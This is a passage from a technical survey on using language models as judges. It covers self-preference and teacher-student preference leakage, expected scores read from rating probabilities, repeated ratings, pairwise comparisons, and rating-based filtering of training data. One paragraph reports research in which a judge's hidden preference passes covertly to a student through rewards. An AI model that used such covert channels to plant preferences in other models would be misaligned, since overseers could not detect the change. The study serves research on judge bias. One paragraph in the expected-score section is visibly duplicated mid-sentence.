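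Awuni and colleagues measured each judge's bias towards its own model family by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. The Qwen judge favoured Qwen's answers 62.0% of the time, with ties counted as half, and the other three judges did so 54.4% of the time, which gives a bias of 7.6 percentage points. Yi's bias was also 7.6 points (49.7% from its own judge and 42.1% from the others), Gemma's was 8.4 and Llama's was 3.4. A simpler method compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other families. It gave Qwen a bias of 16.0 points and Yi none (−0.4), but it does not separate bias from answer quality, and Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

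Controlling for length and overall similarity of style did not reduce the effect, and neither did adding human verdicts for the items where people agreed. However, judges gave each token of a related model's answer about twice the probability they gave to a token from another family, and accounting for this difference reduced the estimated preference by 61%. Judges may favor text that resembles their own output, though the analysis does not prove that this is the cause.

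Those were comparisons, and ratings may be less vulnerable to self-preference. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) measured how often judges passed answers that failed a requirement a program could check. They divided each judge's error rate on its own answers by its error rate on answers from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no bias. On instruction-following tasks, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but most of the ratios were below 1.2 and few were statistically distinguishable from 1. Overall scores showed about as much self-preference as checklists of separate requirements, and direct comparisons showed considerably more.

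The ratio was much higher for some judges on programming tasks. GPT-5's was 20, but both of the error rates being compared were small, since 97% of its verdicts were correct. Difficulty also partly explained the high ratios, because strong models tend to fail on tests that are hard to judge. Among tasks of similar difficulty, the ratio mostly fell to between 7 and 15. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of judges did, after adjusting for its general strictness. Llama 4 models showed no self-preference there.

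Other studies found little or no self-preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten judges seemed to favour their own selections, but the effect disappeared after the researchers controlled for quality and excluded two judges that barely distinguished good from bad. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, the judges 5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5 each scored both models' answers almost equally, with gaps of 0.012 and 0.003.

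A developer can't tell from these results whether a given judge is biased, but can easily test for it. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares the rank a medical answer gets from the model that wrote it with the rank the same answer gets from outside judges. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) recommends checking each of a judge's wrong answers against a wrong answer from a model of similar ability, since judges also accept other models' mistakes on hard questions. Neither comparison needs a score for true quality, but the second requires knowing which answers are wrong.

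The usual remedy is a panel of judges from different model families. When Pombal and colleagues replaced a single judge's verdict with the majority vote of five judges, self-preference fell and accuracy stayed the same or improved, but some bias remained. A panel needs no labelled data, but it does require paying to run several capable models.

### Teachers that rate their own students

In distillation, the judge is often the model that taught the student. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun et al., 2025) tested whether such a judge favours its student. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers. The three teachers then compared the students' answers to two sets of questions.

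The preference leakage score compares two teachers' verdicts on the same students. If a student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, its own teacher's figure is 20% above the average of the two. The score averages this excess over the two students. With Mistral students, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. Because the score measures only how the two judges differ, a preference they share cancels out, so the last result doesn't show that GPT-4o and Llama are unbiased.

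Closer relationships produced larger scores:

| Judge's relationship to the model that wrote the training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data came from a model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The training method mattered as much. Training on the teacher's text gave the 23.6%, while training on the teacher's preferences between two responses gave only 5.2%. In OVD, the student also trains on the teacher's own trajectories and may pick up their style, so later ratings could rise without any improvement in reasoning. The effect should be smaller in mathematics, because questions with a definite answer showed the least leakage.

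The judges did not seem to recognise their students. When asked whether a response came from their own student, they were right 41% to 53% of the time, which is close to chance. The text did contain clues, since a small classifier trained to tell the three teachers' students apart was 82.4% accurate. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing their formatting instead lowered it to 9.8%. For Llama and Gemini, either change lowered the score only from 18.8% to about 14.5%.

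Corrections had mixed success. Li, Sun and colleagues collected human verdicts on pairs in which one answer came from a student of GPT-4. They measured the bias as how often the judge wrongly favoured the student, minus how often it wrongly favoured the other model. The bias was 17.8 percentage points without correction, 18.3 when the judge was warned about it, 18.7 when the answers were paraphrased, and 15.6 when the judge was asked to reason first. Contextual calibration, which here used a separate set of examples to estimate the bias and adjust the scores, reduced it to 7.3. The developer therefore needs examples that resemble the student's answers, and human verdicts to check that the adjustment works.

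In group-relative training, if a teacher adds a fixed bonus to its ratings of a related student's answers, the bonus does no harm, because all the answers in a group normally come from that student and the bonus cancels. The teacher's preference for some of those answers over others still affects the advantages. A fixed bonus for the teacher's style would also change the advantages if the ratings served as rewards and a group mixed the student's answers with the teacher's own.

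Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, show that group-relative training can pass on a judge's preferences even when nothing in the text reveals them. The students, models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers. The judge was the same model as the student, but modified to prefer one animal, for example with the instruction "You love elephants". It rewarded each list with the log probability it assigned to the text. After 80 training steps, Kim and Choi compared each student with one whose judge preferred a different animal.

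The student's preference had clearly moved towards its judge's animal in 17 of the 46 usable combinations of student, judge, animal pair and type of text. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%, and they seldom changed what the student said when asked. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed only the part of the reward on which the two judges differed, which made up a few per cent of its variance. Replacing the eight rewards in a group with their ranks made no detectable difference in the two cases tested, so the order of the answers was enough to pass on the preference.

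Judges from another family or with 8 billion parameters had no detectable effect, which suggests that a larger, unrelated teacher poses less of this risk. The rewards were also continuous rather than written ratings, and rounding them to ten levels would hide many of the tiny differences between answers. But if the judge samples its rating, a slight preference can still make an 8 more likely than a 7, and that difference could add up over many training steps.

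## Getting a finer score from a coarse scale

The expected score can separate answers that get the same written rating. Suppose a judge gives ratings of 7, 8 and 9 probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 for one answer, and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 for another. The most probable rating is 8 both times, but the expected scores are

A teacher model that rates answers in whole numbers can produce a finer score if each possible rating is weighted by the probability the model assigns to it. For example, a model might assign probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 to ratings of 7, 8 and 9 for one answer, and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 for another. The most likely rating is 8 for both answers, but their weighted averages differ. The first scores 0.1 × 7 + 0.5 × 8 + 0.4 × 9 = 8.3, and the second scores 0.4 × 7 + 0.5 × 8 + 0.1 × 9 = 7.7.

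If the software samples one rating for each answer, the first answer gets the higher rating 56% of the time, the two tie 33% of the time, and the second gets the higher rating 11% of the time. The expected scores always put the first answer ahead, but computing them requires the judge's probabilities. If the teacher returns only text, a developer has to estimate the expected scores from repeated ratings or ask a different kind of question.

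### Reading the expected score

Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-Eval*, were early users of expected scores. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the method, the judge first writes a list of evaluation steps and then rates the text from 1 to 5. The software computes

score = Σ s · p(s) / Σ p(s),

where p(s) is the probability of level s and both sums run over the levels. The division removes any probability that the judge gave to tokens outside the scale, such as a space. Researchers still use the method. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), for example, GPT-4o scores the safety of replies from 0 to 100 in this way.

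The formula is easiest to apply when each level is a single token. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) notes that some commercial services reveal only the 20 most probable tokens. That covers a ten-level scale but may leave out some levels of a 100-level one.

### Mean against mode

In their study of judgment distributions, Wang, Zhang and Choi found many ties among the most probable digits and measured how much those ties reduced accuracy. The judges rated pairs of answers from MT-Bench and from RewardBench, a set of nearly 3,000 pairs with a labelled winner. They compared the mean of the judge's distribution (the expected score) with its mode (the most probable rating), giving one point for a correct ranking and half a point for a tie. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons.

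The table gives RewardBench results for judges that rated without explaining first. The rounded mean is the expected score rounded to the nearest level.

| Judge | Levels | Accuracy, mode | Accuracy, rounded mean | Accuracy, mean | Ties, mode | Ties, rounded mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 | 84.0% | 85.2% | 88.0% | 17% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 99 | 81.7% | 86.5% | 86.7% | 20% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9 | 72.2% | 75.0% | 79.3% | 35% | 26% |
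| Llama-3.1-8B | 99 | 72.0% | 78.5% | 79.3% | 24% | 7% |

On a nine-level scale, nearly all of the expected score's advantage over the written rating comes from breaking ties. GPT-4o's written ratings tied on 17% of pairs, and its expected scores were right on 72% of those. Breaking the ties therefore added 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 percentage points, to a total gain of 4.0. For Llama, the same calculation gives 6.7 of 7.1 points. Where the written ratings differed, the two methods were about equally accurate.

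Adding levels to the scale worked less well than using the probabilities. With 99 levels, GPT-4o's most probable ratings tied slightly more often than with nine, perhaps because judges favour round numbers on long scales. The longer scale did reduce ties in the rounded mean. But the unrounded mean was no more accurate with 99 levels than with nine for Llama, and was 1.3 points less accurate for GPT-4o.

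### Judges that are almost certain

The expected score adds little when nearly all the probability is on one level, as it often is after the judge writes an explanation. When the judges explained themselves before scoring, the expected score's advantage shrank from 4.0 to 2.3 points for GPT-4o and from 7.1 to 3.1 points for Llama.

Some of the uncertainty has then moved from the digit to the explanation. Over many calls,

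variance of ratings = average variance after an explanation + variance between explanations,

where the last term is the variance of the expected scores that follow different explanations. Reading the probabilities after one explanation captures only the uncertainty that remains at that point. To include the rest, a developer must sample several explanations and average their expected scores.

Wang and colleagues recommend asking the judge for a rating without an explanation, which made the expected score more accurate in 30 of 40 comparisons. But they tested only one style of brief explanation, and the models they used as judges are now old. The advice is also risky for mathematics, where GPT-4 missed far fewer wrong answers after it had solved the problem itself.

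Some judges give one score almost all the probability, even without an explanation. In *Unused information in token probability distribution of generative LLM*, Zawistowski (2024) found that the expected score barely differed from the written one at ordinary temperatures. Zawistowski therefore divided the logits by a temperature of 10 before computing the probabilities. If a judge gives a 4 a probability of 0.999 and a 5 the remaining 0.001, the expected score is 4.001. At a temperature of 10, the probabilities become about 0.67 and 0.33, which raises the expected score to 4.33.

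This raised the correlation between Mixtral's relevance ratings of summaries and human ratings from 0.457 to 0.555, and the correlation for the smaller Mistral-7B from 0.064 to 0.284. But much of Mistral-7B's gain may have come from reducing the effect of the order in which the prompt listed the rating levels. Averaging its written ratings from prompts with opposite orders, without using probabilities, raised the correlation to 0.245.

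A developer can also train a judge so that its expected score, the average of the possible ratings weighted by their probabilities, matches a fractional expert score. In *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (Ji, Tan and colleagues, 2026), experts scored proof steps from 1 to 5, with fractions allowed. A judge trained to write whole numbers learns to give a 4 both to steps the experts scored 3.6 and to steps they scored 4.4. The paper adds a training penalty of (expected score − expert score)², so that the judge still writes a 4 but its expected score is 3.6 or 4.4.

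On 400 test examples, this 1.5-billion-parameter judge ranked a correct proposal above a flawed one 84.6% of the time, compared with 78.5% for a judge with ordinary training and written scores. The squared error on logic fell from 0.485 to 0.334. Rounding evenly spread scores to whole numbers adds about 0.083 to the squared error, so removing the rounding can't explain the whole improvement. Ji and colleagues did not report expected scores for the ordinarily trained judge, so their results don't separate the effect of the training from that of reading the probabilities.

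### TrustJudge and lost information

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) argues for expected scores by proving that two different probability distributions over ratings can produce the same written rating but different expected scores. For example, a judge might be certain of an 8 for one answer and give another answer probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 for 7, 8 and 9. Both answers get a written 8, but their expected scores are 8.0 and 8.3.

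The theorem shows only that such pairs exist. It does not show that the extra information concerns quality rather than a bias, such as a preference for long answers. An expected score also loses information, because it reduces a distribution to one number. If the judge gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 to ratings of 6, 7 and 9, the expected score is 8.0, the same as if it had given a rating of 8 with certainty, although the most probable rating is 9 in the first case and 8 in the second.

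TrustJudge asks the judge model for a rating on a 100-point scale, uses the model's probabilities for each score to calculate the expected score, and converts the result to the original 5-point scale. To test it, Wang, Song and colleagues counted how often a judge's scores for two answers conflicted with its direct comparison of them. With Llama-3.1-70B as judge, the conflict rate fell from 23.3% to 14.9%. A G-Eval-style score, which also uses the probabilities, reached 15.8%, so most of the improvement came from using them. Equal scores count as a conflict whenever the direct comparison has a winner, so breaking ties tends to lower the rate.

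Agreement with human-checked scores improved less clearly. Across four judges, TrustJudge's score was closer to the human-checked score than the ordinary written score was in 45% to 57% of cases on the 5-point scale and 52% to 56% on the 100-point scale. On either scale, 50% would mean no difference between the two methods.

The printed formula also probably contains a mistake, because it applies softmax to probabilities, while the text describes applying it to logits. On a 100-point scale, the formula as printed would give 51.3 to an answer the judge was certain deserved 100 and 49.7 to one it was certain deserved 1.

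Wang, Song and colleagues also used the scores to choose pairs of better and worse answers for preference training. GPT-4o then compared the resulting students' answers with those of a reference model. The Llama-3.1-8B student won 24.2% of comparisons after training with TrustJudge's scores and 20.9% after training with written 5-point ratings. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 18.8% and 15.1%. Gains of 16.2 and 10.7 points are relative to students with no preference training, though the paper describes them as gains over the 5-point ratings. After adjusting for answer length, the advantage over 5-point ratings was 1.4 and 1.7 points. The experiment changed both the scale and the way of reading it, so it doesn't show which change helped.

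### LLM-as-a-Verifier

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses expected scores to evaluate the work of AI agents. Its judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads two trajectories in one prompt and scores each for correctness on a 20-level scale. The levels are letters so that each is a single token.

In their illustrative example, an agent had to speed up a database query without changing its output. Two trajectories produced faster queries, but only one checked its query properly against the original, and the other failed the hidden test. The judge scored this pair 100 times:

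| Score | Correct trajectory higher | Tie | Correct trajectory lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written, 5 levels | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected, 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

Expected scores removed all the ties but also produced some wrong rankings, which the written scores never did. Counting each tie as half a success gives 56, 69 and 77 out of 100, and the difference between 69 and 77 could easily be due to chance. Averaging all 100 written scores would also have ranked the pair correctly, because the correct trajectory sometimes scored higher and never scored lower. A single chosen pair is weak evidence of how much expected scores help on other pairs.

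The benchmark results are better evidence. On Terminal-Bench, a set of long command-line tasks, expected scores ranked the successful trajectory above the failed one in 74.7% of pairs when each trajectory was evaluated once, and in 77.5% when 16 evaluations were averaged. Written scores tied in 26.7% of pairs with one evaluation and in 5.5% with 16, while expected scores never tied. A single expected score was about as accurate as the average of 16 written scores.

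Kwok and colleagues also report that accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.5% as "granularity" increased from 1 to 20. A scale with one level could not rank anything, so a granularity of 1 probably means using only the most likely level. If so, the result compares the mode with the mean and does not test a longer scale.

The average gap between the scores of correct and incorrect trajectories, divided by its standard deviation, rose only from 0.775 to 0.799. If the gaps followed a normal distribution, this change would raise accuracy by less than one percentage point. The 4.4-point gain more likely came from breaking ties, which appear to count as failures.

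Kwok and colleagues used the full method to choose among five attempts at each Terminal-Bench task. The success rate rose from 83.1% to 86.5%, or about three more of the 89 tasks, while a perfect judge would have reached 92.1%. They also added the judge's preferences to the reward when training Qwen3-8B on mathematics, and the model reached the same accuracy in about 10% fewer steps. They didn't test written scores in either experiment, so we can't tell how much the finer score helped.

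GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 return only text. Kwok and colleagues' workaround has GPT-5.5 write its reasoning about two trajectories, then passes that reasoning to Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose probabilities supply the expected scores. With one evaluation, accuracy was 80.1%, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own written scores from 1 to 10. However, the test counts a tie as a failure. The fourth column below counts it as half a success, which is what choosing at random would achieve:

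| Evaluations averaged | GPT-5.5 written, accuracy | Ties | Accuracy with ties as half | Workaround, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9% | 10.9% | 80.4% | 80.1% |
| 4 | 77.6% | 7.0% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| 16 | 79.1% | 5.0% | 81.6% | 81.2% |

When ties were broken at random, GPT-5.5's whole-number ratings were as accurate as the expected scores, so the second model's probabilities did not improve accuracy on this measure.

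### Averaging repeated ratings

When a teacher returns only text, a developer can sample several ratings and average them. The average estimates the expected score, with a standard error equal to the ratings' standard deviation divided by √k for k ratings. In the example with expected scores of 8.3 and 7.7, the ratings of each answer have a standard deviation of 0.64. Averaging eight ratings reduces the standard error to 0.23, and the first answer then scores higher about 95% of the time, compared with 56% for single ratings. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) estimated G-Eval scores by averaging 20 ratings sampled at a temperature of 1.

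Averaging can express values between levels only because the ratings vary. Suppose a judge estimates an answer's score at 8.3 and writes the nearest whole number. If the estimate never changes, every rating is 8, and so is the average. If the estimate varies around 8.3 between calls with a standard deviation of 0.5, the judge writes 9 in about a third of calls and occasionally 7, and the long-run average is 8.30. With a standard deviation of only 0.1, the estimate rarely reaches 8.5, and the average is 8.02. Greedy decoding removes most of this variation, so averaging works better with sampling.

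The method therefore can't help with a judge that writes 8 every time, although the judge's probabilities may still distinguish the answers. Most judges vary more. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), at least one in five ratings differed from the most common of the ten sampled at a temperature of 0.7.

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, measured the gain from averaging several ratings on RewardBench 2, where a judge must give the best of four answers the highest rating. GPT-5.4, rating from 1 to 10, succeeded on 71.7% of questions with one rating per answer and 81.5% with the average of eight. Ties fell from 20.4% to 4.5%. Averaging three ratings gave about 70% of the gain. Even at a temperature of 0, averaging eight ratings raised accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1%, because the service's outputs still varied.

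This test also counts every tie as a failure. If each tie were between the best answer and one other, choosing at random would raise the figures to 81.9% and 83.8%, and the gain would be about 2 points instead of 9.8. Some ties probably involved more answers or excluded the best one, so the true gain over random choice should be between about 2 and 9.8 points.

Eight ratings can cost less than eight times as much as one if the service charges for reading the prompt only once. If reading the prompt costs I and writing one reply costs O, k separate calls cost k(I + O), while sampling k replies in one call can cost I + kO. For GPT-5.4, eight ratings cost about five times as much as one. Repeating a cheaper judge was better value. Eight ratings from Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 84.8% at 1.3 times the cost of a single GPT-5.4 rating.

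Repeating every rating during training takes many teacher calls. OVD's mathematics runs sampled eight trajectories per problem, so rating each one eight times would require 64 ratings per problem, or many more if the teacher rated every step. A developer can save calls by repeating only uncertain ratings. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) sends the next call to the item with the largest σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the item's ratings and n is the number collected so far. An item with a variance of 4 and eight ratings (σ²/n = 0.5) gets the next call ahead of one with a variance of 0.2 and two ratings (σ²/n = 0.1).

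DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter judge described in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), writes a new set of principles and a critique based on them for each sample, rather than resampling only the final number. It then combines the samples' scores by voting. Adding a model to guide the voting improved the results further. Sampling more critiques could improve performance more than using a larger judge. Voting needs only the judge's text output, but each vote takes more compute than sampling another digit because it requires a full critique.

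### Adding up yes-or-no criteria

A developer can also replace one rating with several yes-or-no questions. Ten equally weighted questions give a total from 0 to 10, and the judge never has to decide how a 7 differs from an 8. This method needs only the judge's text output, but the questions must cover different aspects of quality. If all ten depend on whether the final answer is right, most totals will be close to 0 or 10.

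Asking the judge for the total in one reply takes the least compute. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) prompts GPT-4o to add a point for each criterion that an answer meets, up to five. GPT-4o is told to write the total before its explanation, so nothing ensures that it checks each criterion separately. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the judge sees one criterion at a time and writes Yes or No, so each criterion needs its own reply.

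If the judge reveals its probabilities, each verdict can be a fraction:

p = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

Suppose one answer gets 0.95, 0.90 and 0.45 on three criteria, and another gets 0.60, 0.55 and 0.05. The most probable verdicts give both answers a total of 2, but the fractions add up to 2.30 and 1.20.

Kwok and colleagues split correctness into three criteria: whether the trajectory met the task's requirements, whether its output had the right format and whether the logs were free of errors. Scoring on a single criterion gave an accuracy of 75.2% to 76.4%, and averaging the scores for all three gave 78.3%. These were expected scores on a 20-level scale rather than yes-or-no verdicts, but the principle of combining narrower judgements is the same. Part of the gain may come from averaging three times as many scores.

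### Turning comparisons into scores

Comparisons also work with a text-only teacher, which need only name the better of two answers. The simplest score is the share of comparisons that an answer wins. The Bradley–Terry model instead gives each answer a strength s and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(i) − s(j)))).

Software chooses the strengths that best fit the verdicts. An answer one unit stronger than another should win 73% of their comparisons.

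The number of pairwise comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers. Eight answers form 28 pairs, so asking about each pair in both orders, to offset any preference for the answer shown first, takes 56 calls, while rating each answer once takes eight. Kwok and colleagues reduce the number by comparing every attempt with two others and then only with the leaders. With 20 attempts per Terminal-Bench task, this method selected a successful attempt 65.8% of the time, using 2,570 comparisons across the benchmark. Comparing all pairs raised the success rate to 67.4% but took 13,111 comparisons. Choosing at random would have succeeded 52.6% of the time.

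Some judges are more accurate when they compare answers, and others when they rate each answer separately. In Wang and colleagues' RewardBench tests where judges gave no explanations, GPT-4o was 90.5% accurate when comparing and 88.0% when rating, using its probabilities for both. Llama-3.1-8B was much more accurate when rating (79.3%) than when comparing (68.6%).

Verdicts can also contradict one another. A judge may prefer A to B and B to C but C to A, or rate A equal to B and B equal to C but prefer A to C. In Wang, Song and colleagues' tests, 15.2% of sets of five answers contained such a contradiction with Llama-3.1-70B as judge, and 54.7% did with the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2. Adding the probabilities from both orders of presentation before choosing a winner reduced these figures to 4.4% and 17.8%, but a teacher that returns only text doesn't provide those probabilities.

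Comparisons within a group also don't show whether any answer is good enough. If all eight of a student's attempts are wrong, one of them can still win every comparison. A method such as OVD, which keeps answers above a fixed threshold, would need to compare each attempt with reference answers of known quality.

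## Filtering training data by rating

Data filtering removes low-rated examples before training starts, whereas OVD replaces low-rated trajectories while the student trains. How much filtering helps depends on how many examples the developer keeps and how closely the ratings follow true quality.

### What selection can gain

Suppose ratings and true quality are jointly normal, which means that both follow bell curves and average quality rises in a straight line with the rating. The kept examples then exceed the pool's average quality by

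average gain = i · ρ · σ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality in the pool, ρ is the correlation between rating and quality, and i is the average rating of the kept examples, in standard deviations above the pool's average. If the developer keeps the top share p, then i = h/p, where h is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off. For the top 10%, h is 0.1755 and i is 1.755. With a correlation of 0.5, the average true quality of the top 10% is 0.88 standard deviations above the pool's average.

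| Share kept | i | Gain, ρ = 0.3 | Gain, ρ = 0.5 | Gain, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.798 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 1.400 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 1.755 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 1.40 |
| 5% | 2.063 | 0.62 | 1.03 | 1.65 |
| 1% | 2.665 | 0.80 | 1.33 | 2.13 |

Stricter selection brings diminishing returns. With ρ at 0.5, keeping the top 5% instead of the top 10% raises the mean quality of the kept data by 0.15 standard deviations but halves the amount of data. Reducing random error in the ratings can raise quality as much without discarding more data. If one rating has a reliability of 0.64, the average of four has a reliability of 0.88. Using that average raises ρ from 0.50 to 0.59, and the mean quality of the top 10% is then 1.03 standard deviations above the pool's mean.

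A developer has to measure ρ on the kind of choice they are making. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied 5,000 prompts with four answers each. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt. By the formula, a judge should achieve a fraction ρ of the gain from perfect selection. This judge achieved 21%, much closer to the 27% expected from the within-prompt correlation than to the 47% expected from the overall one.

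### When the scale misses the budget

The formula assumes that the developer can keep any share of the pool, but ties between whole-number ratings often prevent this. Suppose 6% of examples score 9, 29% score 8, and the budget is 10%. The developer keeps all the 9s and picks the other 4% at random from the 8s, taking about one in seven. If the ratings are a rounded version of a normal score, i falls from 1.755 to 1.54. With ρ at 0.5, the gain drops 12%, from 0.88 to 0.77 standard deviations. Keeping only the 9s avoids the random choice but leaves 40% of the budget unused.

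The gaps between cut-offs can be much wider. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT rate the 52,002 examples in Alpaca, a set of instructions with model-written answers, from 0 to 5 for accuracy. A threshold of 4.5 kept 9,229 examples, or 18%, while a threshold of 4.0 kept about 39,000, or 75%. A developer who wanted 20,000 examples would have had to pick about 11,000 of the 30,000 between those thresholds without help from the ratings.

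### AlpaGasus

AlpaGasus showed early on that filtering by a model's ratings could produce a better student from less data. Chen and colleagues trained LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the 9,229 examples that passed the 4.5 threshold. Training the smaller model took 14 minutes, compared with 80 minutes on the full set of 52,002 examples. GPT-4 then compared each student's answers to 730 prompts from four test sets with those of a model trained on the full set, and preferred the filtered student on all four.

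GPT-4 and ChatGPT come from the same developer, so the filter and the test could be biased toward the same kinds of response. But a small human study supports the result. Three people compared the 13-billion-parameter models on 160 prompts, and the majority preferred the filtered student on 63, the full-data student on 33 and neither on 64.

The gains were smaller on benchmarks with fixed answers. Compared with 9,000 random examples, the filtered set raised the average over four benchmarks by 1.1 points for the smaller model and 0.8 for the larger. Both models improved on every benchmark, although on HumanEval, a programming test, the improvement was one problem out of 164. Compared with the full dataset, the filtered set gave an average about 0.2 points lower, with slightly better scores on three benchmarks and a score about 2 points worse on MMLU, which tests knowledge. Judging by these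 tests, the main benefit of filtering the full dataset was shorter training time.

The students trained on 39,000 examples beat the full-data students on only two of the four sets of prompts, so including the weaker examples, rated between 4.0 and 4.5, reduced the benefit of filtering. But a strict threshold leaves fewer examples, and when Chen and colleagues trained on random subsets of the best 9,229, the students got worse as the subsets shrank to 6,000 and 3,000. The selection formula accounts for the average quality of the examples but not for the benefit of having more of them.

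### FineWeb-Edu

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) filtered 15 trillion tokens of web text with the same kind of regression model as *From Data to Device*, trained to predict a large model's ratings of a sample. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. It was prompted to give one point for each of five criteria and to write a short justification before the total. This additive prompt worked better than one for a single rating based on predefined categories.

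The developers then fitted a linear regression to 410,000 of these ratings. Its inputs were embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a small language model uses to represent a page's content. A regression fitted by least squares predicts the average rating of pages with similar embeddings. If Llama gives 60% of such pages a 2 and 40% a 3, the prediction is 2.4, even though Llama gave only whole-number ratings. Because the regression averages over many pages, it needs only the written ratings, whereas an expected score needs the judge's probabilities for each page. Averaging over pages cancels random error but not a consistent preference, such as one for an encyclopaedic style.

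The developers discarded this extra resolution by rounding the predictions to whole numbers, and kept pages that scored at least 3. On the 50,000 ratings held back for testing, the classifier's decisions had an F1 score of 82%. F1 combines the share of kept pages that Llama had rated 3 or more with the share of all pages rated 3 or more that the classifier kept. The figure therefore measures agreement with Llama rather than educational value.

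Rounding the predictions also limited the developers' choice of how much data to keep. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes another web dataset built from FineWeb, the threshold of 3 kept 1.3 trillion tokens, while a threshold of 2 kept 5.4 trillion. Those amounts were 9% and 36% of the total, and with the unrounded predictions the developers could have kept any share in between.

To choose the threshold, they trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each candidate set. A threshold of 3 gave the best average accuracy, and stricter filters did not improve it further. It also best balanced performance on knowledge and reasoning tests with performance on other tests such as HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. In a larger run on 350 billion tokens, filtering raised accuracy on MMLU from 33% to 37% and on ARC, a set of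 school science questions, from 46% to 57%.

These gains came with worse performance on other kinds of text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Filtering lowered it from 32.3 to 23.4 on scientific papers, but raised it from 14.5 to 18.3 on general web pages and from 23.8 to 29.9 on Reddit posts. The filtered data contained more about education and history and less about business, entertainment and travel. This filter may therefore discard pages that would help a model understand customer reviews.

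Style influences the classifier too. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while preserving their information. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6% of the rewritten pages passed the threshold of 3 although the originals had failed it. Some of that rise may be deserved, because the scoring prompt awards points for clear and coherent writing. But Llama's ratings also seem generous. On 100 pages whose scores had changed a lot after rewriting, human raters using the same prompt gave scores 0.77 points lower on average than a newer Llama model. The gap on ordinary pages could be smaller.

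Better test results also don't prove that a filter finds the kind of text it is meant to find. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, filtering by resemblance to a high-quality collection improved downstream task results, but the student did not necessarily get better at predicting that collection. The paper's explanation is that the filter favours only the documents in the collection least like ordinary web text, and that these happen to suit the tasks.

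### Comparing documents in pairs

*QuRating* (2024) also trains a small model to score web text, but starts from comparisons. GPT-3.5-turbo judged which text in each of 250,000 pairs was better on each of four criteria. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and averaged several answers to get a confidence, such as 0.8 that text B was better than text A. They then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model to score each text on each criterion, so that the difference between two texts' scores predicts the confidence. The trained model chose the same text as GPT-3.5-turbo in over 93% of held-out test pairs.

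The resulting scores are continuous, so a developer can keep exactly 10% of the pool. A regression trained on direct ratings also gives continuous scores if the developer doesn't round them. Direct ratings can show whether a text is good enough, which scores from comparisons can't. In FineWeb-Edu, for example, a 3 describes a page suitable for use in a school. Comparisons also took more calls. QuRating needed at least 500,000 for each criterion because it judged each pair in both orders, while FineWeb-Edu needed 460,000 in total.

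### Correcting the ratings with DS2

Pang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems*, propose a method called DS2 that tries to find and correct wrong ratings without any trusted scores. A judge first rates each example from 0 to 5. DS2 then estimates a transition matrix, a table of the probabilities

T(i, j) = P(rating is j, given that the true level is i).

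A judge that made no mistakes would have 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere.

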